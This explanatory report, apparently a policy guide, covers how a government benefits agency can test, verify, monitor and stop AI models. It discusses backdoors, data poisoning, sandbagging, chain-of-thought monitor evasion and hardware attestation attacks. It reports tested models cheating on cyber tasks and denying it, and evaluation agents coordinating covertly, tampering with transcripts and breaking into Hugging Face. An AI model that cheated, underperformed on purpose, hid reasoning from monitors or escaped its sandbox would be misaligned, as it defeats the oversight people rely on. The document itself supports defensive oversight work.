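### Backdoors and hidden objectives

Unlike evaluation awareness, which can arise unintentionally, a backdoor is usually planted deliberately, and its trigger may never appear in a test. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that testing cannot be relied on to find backdoors. Whoever trains a classifier can hide one so well that no tester with black-box access and realistic computing power could find even one input on which the classifier differs from the clean version. This holds for any type of classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most online commerce already depends on.

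They also proved a result about white-box access for a narrower range of models. For certain simple networks, even a tester with all the weights and the training data could not tell a backdoored model from a clean one, provided that some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts think. That proof does not cover large language models. The two results rule out a general promise that black-box testing will expose a backdoor if the tester works hard enough. Both concern a malicious and skilled trainer, and neither shows that any supplier has planted a backdoor.

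Someone other than the supplier could also plant a backdoor, by writing text for the internet that is later gathered to train a language model. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, found that poisoning training data in this way may be easier than researchers had thought. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a harmless test backdoor, both in a model with 600 million weights and in one with 13 billion.

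Detection works better in practice than the theorem might suggest, partly because the backdoors researchers plant in experiments are not built on cryptography. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models that wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A simple probe on the models' activations distinguished the two cases almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. But the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the text, so it is better suited to monitoring a system in use than to testing one before approval.

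In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that testers can use to search for the trigger without knowing what it is. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It also needs the model's weights, so the housing agency could not use it on a rented model.

Hidden objectives are aims that a model acquires in training and does not reveal. They pose a similar problem for testers. In the 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, only the team with black-box access missed the planted flaw. Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same task, with tools for examining the model's internal computation. The agent found the cause in 13 per cent of single investigations, and pooling many investigations raised the figure to 42 per cent. An agency that relied on such an agent could therefore expect it to miss more than half of flaws like this one, even with white-box access.

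A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI tested ten methods of detecting it. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. An agency that wants to know what a model can do should negotiate the right to train it as well as query it.

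### What testing does well

Many of these problems concern tests that find nothing wrong. A failed test is much stronger evidence. For example, one malicious pull request was enough to show that Mythos 5 could attack a stranger's project. Success in a test of ability is also strong evidence. In one common design, AISI gives models hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty and records the average success rate at each. A model that solves a challenge unaided has shown that it has the ability to do so, whatever it infers about the purpose of the test.

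Such tests let governments compare models and follow trends. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it was behind the leading closed American models. A ministry can use these results to estimate how long it has before anyone can download an ability that only a few companies now offer.

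Tests can also show when a safeguard fails. AISI examined protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal was effective and selective, but further training could undo it. This finding is more useful to an agency than a statement that the safeguard passed.

Capability scores can also mislead. AISI found that limiting an agent's computation changes its measured result, so a low score may only reflect a small compute budget. A high score may reflect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts as well as the scores. AISI calls finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than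 finding out what it can do.

The housing agency mostly needs to know about common mistakes, and a modest test is enough to measure them. If the model misreads 5 per cent of letters, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate. The agency can also compare two suppliers' models on the same letters. It can collect extra letters from small groups of claimants, so that the bound on the error rate for people in temporary accommodation is based on 3,000 letters rather than 30.

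Before approving the model, the agency could also run it for a month on real incoming letters while staff still make every decision. The letters would come from the current caseload, and the model would be less likely to recognise a test because nothing would mark the month as a trial. At 200,000 letters a year, about 16,700 would arrive that month. If the model made no mistakes on them, the result would support a claim that its failure rate is below one in 5,500. To make that claim, staff would have to check the model's answer on every letter, including those where it matched their own decision.

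## How can an agency tell which model is running?

The results of a trial month apply only to the system the agency tried, and the supplier may be running a different one by the time a claimant's letter arrives. A supplier that hosts the model on its own computers can load a newer version, send some letters to a cheaper model, or compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a supplier may do this to cut costs or because the advertised model is busy.

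In the nine-number model, even mild compression can change a decision. If the supplier rounds every weight to the nearest half, eight stay the same and the 0.1 in the formula for *b* becomes 0. For a claimant with an 8 per cent gap and four employers, *b* falls from 0.8 to 0 and the score rises from −0.1 to 1.5, so the compressed model flags a claim that the approved model passed. Large language models usually change less. Cai and colleagues compared five of them with compressed versions and found that most scores on standard tests were close, although the smaller Llama 3 model's score on a mathematics test fell from about 20 to 15 per cent.

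### What has to stay the same

The agency's test results depend on more than the weights.

| What must stay fixed | A change that could invalidate the tests |
|---|---|
| Weights | A new release, further training or a substitute model |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| Settings for choosing words | More randomness, or a penalty for repeating words |
| Limits on length | Less room for written reasoning, or cutting off long letters |
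| Instructions | A line that the supplier adds ahead of the agency's own |
| Tools and documents | A new edition of the benefit rules that the model consults |
| Serving software | A bug, or a filter that blocks some letters |

Faults of the kind in the table's last row have affected paying customers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that, without any change to the weights, kept models from outputting their most likely words for weeks. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions.

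The agency cannot freeze everything, because benefit rules change and software needs security repairs. But it can reduce the work of re-approval by running the old and new versions on the same letters. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 16,700 letters that arrive in a month. Where they agree, any mistake the new version makes is one the old version also made, so staff can find every error the update introduced that month by reading only those 50 letters. The contract would need to require the supplier to announce the update and keep the old version running for a while. The agency also needs its own way to detect unannounced changes.

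### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The agency computes and records the hash of the weights it tested. Each time the model starts, software computes the hash again and doesn't load the file if the two hashes differ. The agency can do the same for the instructions, settings and documents.

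Checking a model's weights by hashing them is quick. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes two gigabytes a second can process in 70 seconds.

A supplier can also sign the hash with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm where the file came from. But a signature does not show that the agency approved the file, because any new version the supplier signs will also have a valid signature.

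Hashes work well when the agency runs the model on its own machines and trusts the staff and software that do the checking. Even then, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that an attacker could alter the weights after the check, on their way to the graphics processor (the chip that runs the model) or in its memory. If the supplier runs the model, the agency has only the hash the supplier sends, and a dishonest supplier could send the approved hash while running a different model.

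### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation provides evidence from the chip instead of the supplier. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on current hardware. The main processor encrypts a protected area of memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. When software starts there, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the agency can trace to the manufacturer. The graphics processor adds its own signed report. The agency compares the reports with the values it expects before it sends any letters.

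The signed hash covers the software that starts but not the weights, so the software must check the hash of the weights itself. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to inspect the software and obtain the correct hashes, or they will have nothing to compare the report with.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured machines, including for a model with 229 billion weights. Poorly configured machines slowed by 30 to 40 per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports slowdowns of 4 to 8 per cent on an older generation of chips.

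The agency has to trust the chip maker. It also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, because manufacturers gave up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Several research teams have recently exploited this weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from Intel processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running software with no protection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed only $159 worth of parts and brief access to a server to make a rogue machine pass as an approved one. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent physical attacks.

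Other attacks need no physical tampering. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that forges valid reports on AMD processors. The attacker must control the server's management software and firmware, as a cloud operator does, and AMD's design is supposed to withstand such an attacker. AMD released a first fix in August and planned to send server makers another in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). A weakness in the connection can also defeat the check. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a customer can verify a genuine server and still send data to a different one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this diversion.

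Attestation is therefore good protection against mistakes and against a supplier who doesn't control the building, but much weaker against a supplier who owns the servers and is determined to cheat. The agency could reduce that risk by having the supplier's model run in a government data centre or with a separate cloud company, and by accepting reports only from particular processors it knows are there.

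### Proofs that a model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a scheme in which the supplier first publishes a hash of the weights, which commits the supplier to one model without revealing the weights. For each letter, the supplier returns an answer and a proof. The agency checks the proof against the published hash and learns that those weights produced that answer, but nothing else about them.

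This would also stop a supplier from showing auditors a fair model while using a biased one on the public. If an auditor records the hash of the model it tested, the agency can demand proofs that match the same hash. However, many of these systems prove a modified version of the calculation. Wang's converts all the model's numbers to integers, and others approximate some of the formulas. The agency would have to run its tests on the version that the proofs cover.

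Proofs used to be very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a time of 803 seconds per proof for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 13 billion weights, and an estimate of 18 days for a text of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. If one proof covers the whole text, the figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that zkLLM would take about 13 minutes. *Sable* also presents a much faster system, which takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight per token on a model with 32 billion weights. Part of the speedup comes from better hardware.

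At that rate, a letter and answer totalling 1,000 tokens would take

32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds ≈ 15 to 24 seconds

For 200,000 letters a year, that is 36 to 56 days of work for one graphics processor, which an agency could afford. But *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a supplier with secret weights might refuse to use them. *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, keeps the weights secret and needs a similar amount of computation per active weight on a larger model. Ordinary processors are far slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

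Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues' *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to every activation before it knows which ones the customer will ask about. The customer then follows a random path back from the output to the input, checking each number on it against the correct weights. Suppose a supplier secretly ran the retrained nine-number model, with −0.5 in place of −2, on the claimant with an 8 per cent gap and four employers. It would report *a* = 2, *b* = 0.8 and a score of 1.1, but the approved weights give a score of −0.1 for the same *a* and *b*, so the check at the output fails.

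This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it reveals some of the model's internal numbers. The guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the approved model, so a lightly compressed version might pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines the two ideas by proving a random sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

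If the agency or an auditor has its own copy of the weights, it could check the supplier's answers without cryptography by running some of the letters through that copy and comparing the results. But the answers may differ even if the supplier is honest.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends on the processor's type, its software and how many other customers' requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times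 with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and ran the same models themselves, again without randomness, the two sets of outputs never matched exactly.

Special software can make results repeatable on one type of chip, so the agency could look for identical answers. For other cases, Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates small differences. The supplier and the checker agree in advance on the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The checker then feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model to find which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If the supplier's token is different, the checker measures how far it scored below the copy's choice. Honest suppliers match on more than 98 per cent of tokens, and when they differ, their token is nearly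 always a close second.

With 300 tokens of output, the method separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 where guessing scores 0.5. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. In one model, a small increase in randomness was hard to detect when honest suppliers used different chips. The supplier does no extra work, and the checker's run takes less computing time than the original because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

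The housing agency's model answers each letter with a single word, "review" or "pass", so collecting 300 tokens would take at least 300 letters. It would probably take many more, because even a compressed model will give the same answer as the original to most letters. Asking the model for a short written reason with each answer would give the checker much more to compare.

### Testing a service from outside

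An agency with only black-box access has to judge from the text it receives. Asking the model its name is unreliable, because the supplier can instruct it to give a particular answer. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but Cai and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed version.

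The largest deceptions have come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and examined 24 models offered by three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. One sold as GPT-5 answered like a small open-weight model. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the test missed 5 per cent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of genuine services. A second test, which compares the distribution of outputs with the official model's, missed almost 19 per cent of substitutions. An agency that buys directly from a developer is in a much better position than these resellers' customers, but it would need the same kinds of test to find out whether the model had changed.

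A supplier can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that the distribution test was no better than chance when a compressed model wrote 20 per cent of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this situation. The auditor runs each answer through their own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely its words are under that model. The auditor then corrects for settings that would make all the answers slightly unusual, and counts those that still stand out. One audit takes 200 requests, less than 16 cents in service charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

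The table shows how often it detected substitution when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the auditor sent requests as an ordinary user would.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller version | 69% | 99% | 100% |
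| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Two older methods, the distribution test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing at 10 per cent in comparable trials. But the last row is discouraging for a public agency, because a developer quietly serving its own previous release is one of the more likely cases. The newer method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an agency that rents a closed model could not use it without the developer's help.

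Audits can also produce false alarms, at a rate of up to 6.9 per cent per audit across 26 honest services. At the highest rate, an agency that audited a service every month would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat the audit before it accuses anyone.

A dishonest supplier might also recognise the audit. If the agency sends well-known test questions, the supplier can route those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Test requests that look like ordinary claimants' letters are harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues stress that a pass means only that the tests found no evidence of substitution.

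### The approved model can still be a bad one

Zhang and colleagues also found that all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut the model's written reasoning to save money. An agency therefore needs to keep measuring accuracy even when it is confident that the weights are genuine.

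A model with exactly the approved weights and settings still has every fault it had when the agency approved it. The nine-number model could pass a hash check every morning, run on attested hardware and supply a valid proof with each score, and still single out people with three employers. If someone planted a backdoor before the agency computed its first hash, the model would pass every later check with the backdoor in place.

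## What can be watched and stopped during use?

A hidden fault in an approved model causes harm in real cases, so the agency also needs to monitor the model during use and be able to stop it. This matters more as agencies give models more to do. The letter-reading model can only answer "review" or "pass", but the housing agency might add AI agents that open claimants' files, fetch tax records, draft replies and propose changes to payments. It could oversee these agents in several layers.

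| Layer | What it would do at the agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Let an agent propose a payment change but not make one | An agent may find a route that nobody thought to close |
| Action log | Record every file opened and every change proposed | Shows harm afterwards without preventing it |
| Monitor of actions | Have a second model check each step, for instance for files unrelated to the claim | Deliberate harm can look like an honest mistake |
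| Monitor of written reasoning | Have a second model read what the agent writes as it works | The text may leave out what matters |
| Monitor of activations | Run a probe on the model's internal numbers | Needs white-box access and labelled examples |
| Stop and rollback | Halt an agent and reverse its changes | Cannot recall a letter that has already gone out |

A monitor can check each action before it happens or run while the model works. Checking beforehand can prevent harm but slows the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor of the second kind, which looks for unauthorised actions when customers use the model. It can pause a conversation, but the model may already have taken harmful actions. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations. If these suggest that the model is about to produce harmful text, the system pauses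 the output while a separate check decides whether to block it.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose the agency's agents perform a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor classifies 99.9 per cent of actions correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 staff hours a day. After a hundred false alarms in a row, staff might well start clearing them without reading them.

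A slower and more expensive monitor could re-examine the flagged actions before a person sees them. The table assumes that this second monitor confirms 90 per cent of true alarms and, except in the last row, 1 per cent of false ones.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 84 |
| Second monitor added | 8.1 | 10 | 1.5 |
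| More sensitive first monitor (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 8.9 | 100 | 9 |
| Second monitor upholds 30% of false alarms | 8.1 | 300 | 26 |

With the second monitor, nearly half the alarms are real, but the agency misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one. The last row shows what could happen if both monitors wrongly flag the same unusual but legitimate actions, which is more likely if they are similar models.

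Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors.

OpenAI has published some flag rates from a simulation that replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. The monitor gave GPT-6 Astra a low-severity flag in 13.6 per cent of them, far too many for people to read. It raised only 34 flags of higher severity, for behaviour such as deleting stored data without asking. The top severity level is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and the monitor has used it only by mistake or in artificial tests. Staff who receive the first genuine alarm at that level will therefore have reason to doubt it.

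Monitors that check one action at a time would also miss how the nine-number model treats people with three employers, because each flag looks ordinary by itself. The agency has to count flags by group. If 400 of a week's claims come from people with three employers and the model flags 10 per cent of all other claims, equal treatment would produce about 40 flags in that group. The count would rarely exceed 52 by chance, so 80 flags would need an explanation.

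### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had set off alarms beforehand. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and agents working on these looked for other ways to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, shared an improvised message board.

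OpenAI's technical report describes several missed chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the message board mattered.

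The agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits both the AI tools that sorted its security signals and the log of more than 17,000 events from which it reconstructed the attack.

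OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and not on research runs like this one. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to cheat, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, says its task did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

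An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. People received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule seems at least as important as the extra monitoring, but it depends on good filtering, because an agency that applied it to a thousand false alarms a day could hardly run its agents.

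The incident also raised doubts about the records. METR found successful tampering in some of the transcripts it evaluated and, as Henry notes, could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the investigators and the monitors used different records. Either way, an agency should have separate software write its log where the agents cannot alter it.

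### How far written reasoning can be relied on

After the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, including training and evaluation. But OpenAI found that this model's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows two abilities that could make written reasoning less reliable.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
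|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions on how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of similar length) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (AISI) | Not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it could solve half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | Not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions were harmless, such as using only lower-case letters, but a model that can control its reasoning this much might also be able to keep incriminating remarks out of it. The last row measures difficulty in time. AISI warns that the newest figure may be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

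OpenAI also gave the models secret harmful tasks and told them to avoid detection. When monitors read only the models' reasoning, GPT-6 Astra escaped detection much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A sensitive monitor that also read Astra's actions caught nearly every case of sabotage. However, the monitoring system in everyday use sometimes ranked such cases too low to alert the security team.

Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably. At the housing agency, an agent that misread eviction letters on purpose might leave the same record as one that misread them by mistake. The agency would have to find the errors by rechecking a random sample of letters.

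Written reasoning may still be useful for monitoring. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to misbehave. Much of the decline occurred because GPT-6 Astra writes less, and at equal length its reasoning was mostly as revealing as its predecessor's. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a harmful plan that needs long reasoning should still be visible.

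OpenAI released the model mainly because it behaves better, with 53 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the monitor that raised the flags relies partly on the model's reasoning, which has become less informative.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can also do more than its predecessors without written reasoning. Activations offer a check that does not depend on what a model writes. Henry describes Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios but wrote in more than 80 per cent of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed activations linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings.

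Activation monitors have limits too. Henry points out that his probes detect whether a concept is present, not what the model intends, and that other researchers who had access to a probe or controlled the model's training have made the probe miss everything. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but the system card does not specify the limit.

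### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Every job has an identification number, and a monitor that detects a serious problem sends that number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly instead of rechecking them for every request.

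If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, which engineers call failing closed. Otherwise, disabling the stop system would leave the models running with no way to halt them.

At a million actions a day, the housing agency's agents would perform about 400 actions in 35 seconds. But people usually take much longer to decide. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert of 19 July came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. The housing agency's agents would perform about 230,000 actions in that time. Even if people decided in 30 minutes, the agents would already have performed about 21,000 actions.

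A stop system also works only on models that somebody knows are running. OpenAI's staff reported shutting down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, but six days later they found another version still in use. Stopping the models did not repair the damage, so responders had to delete accounts that the agents had created and rebuild the affected machines.

### What an agency would need

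The housing agency could build a simpler version of this system. Every request to a model would go through one gateway, which would record the claim, the job and the model version. The gateway would refuse requests from any job that an official had stopped. The agency would need a complete list of its models. Whenever the agents run, it would also need someone on duty with the authority to stop them without consulting a manager first.

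The agency would also need a way to carry on without the model. At 200,000 letters a year, about 800 arrive each working day. If staff take six minutes to check each one, the agency needs ten people for this work alone. Without them, officials will hesitate to stop a model they suspect is faulty. Failing closed should block only the model's output, so that existing benefit payments continue.

Delaying important actions may be more useful than stopping the agents faster. If every payment change takes effect the next morning, an official who halts the agents in the afternoon can still cancel all of that day's changes. Whether the halt takes 35 seconds or five minutes then makes little difference.

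To roll back a model, the agency has to keep the previous approved version ready to run and know which version handled each claim. Loading the old weights doesn't correct past decisions, so if the agency discovers a fault in the letter-reading model after three working days, it must also recheck about 2,400 letters and contact anyone whose claim it handled wrongly.

An agency that rents its model may get some monitoring from the supplier, but should check what this covers. OpenAI does not monitor GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions in one of its developer interfaces. In some uses of another interface, the monitor can alert the customer but cannot link separate requests or pause the work. Because of privacy commitments, OpenAI cannot always explain why it stopped a conversation.

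Before restarting a system, the agency can replay the failure with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. When OpenAI replayed a small set of these cases, a new monitoring system caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and the company rated all the misses low severity. In one miss, the model had tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. A benefits agency would probably take it more seriously if an agent tried to open the files of claimants whose cases it was not handling.

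## Who controls a model that a government buys?

A supplier that can pause an agency's conversations or load new weights shares control over the agency's work. Its share of control depends mainly on who holds the weights and who can change them. The housing agency could rent its letter-reading model as an online service, run a supplier's model inside a government network, download an open-weight model, or use one the state has trained.

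| Arrangement | Choosing the model | Restricting it | Changing it | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's online service | Agency picks from the versions on sale | Agency limits data and tools; supplier adds filters and terms of use | Supplier only, perhaps without notice | Agency or supplier |
| Supplier's model in a government network | Agency accepts or refuses each version | Agency, but terms of use and trained refusals remain | Supplier makes new versions; agency decides when to load them | Agency; supplier can withhold later versions |
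| Open-weight model | Agency picks any public model and can keep it | Agency, within the licence | Agency, by further training | Agency |
| Model trained by the state | State decides what to train | State | State | State |

Suppose the supplier of an online service retires the approved version with 60 days' notice, and the agency needs 90 days to test and approve the next one. For the remaining 30 days, staff would have to read about 16,400 letters themselves, which would take about 1,640 hours at six minutes each. If the agency held the weights and its contract allowed, it could keep running the old version until the new one was approved.

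A state that trains its own model has the most control. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

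A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours for this. At an assumed price of 2.50 dollars an hour, the computing would cost about 11 million dollars. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add to that, but many governments could afford the total. The leading companies spend far more, so a state that trains its own model will probably have to accept a less capable one.

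A state that trained its own model would know what was in the training data, which would help officials find out where an odd rule came from. But the weights would be no easier to interpret than those of a company's model. The housing agency would still depend on the ministry that trained the model, and that ministry, like a company, might retire a version at an inconvenient time.

### Chinese open-weight models

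Several of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A government that downloads one can restrict, change or stop it without anyone's permission, although a foreign company decided what it learned. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send claimants' letters abroad unless the surrounding software gives the model a network connection. But they still contain any behaviour the company trained into the model.

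In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one test, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents based on leading American models. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

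Hidden instructions matter most to a benefits agency because a claimant could put one in a letter. If the model can only answer "review" or "pass", the worst result is a wrong answer, but an agent with access to other people's files could do much more damage.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and newer models have replaced those it tested. Other governments need not rely on its judgement, though, since they can download the weights of the version they plan to use and repeat the tests. They can also retrain the model. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Retraining can correct a known bias, but an agency cannot count on it to remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

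### What US military policy asks

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Two of them closely match understanding and control. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The methods, data sources and documentation must also be auditable. Under the "governable" principle, the department must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

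A department that runs a supplier's model inside a military network can satisfy the second principle fairly easily, because it can switch the model off. The first principle is harder to satisfy if the supplier keeps its training data secret. However, the phrase "appropriate understanding" is flexible and does not require anyone to explain how the model's weights produce an output.

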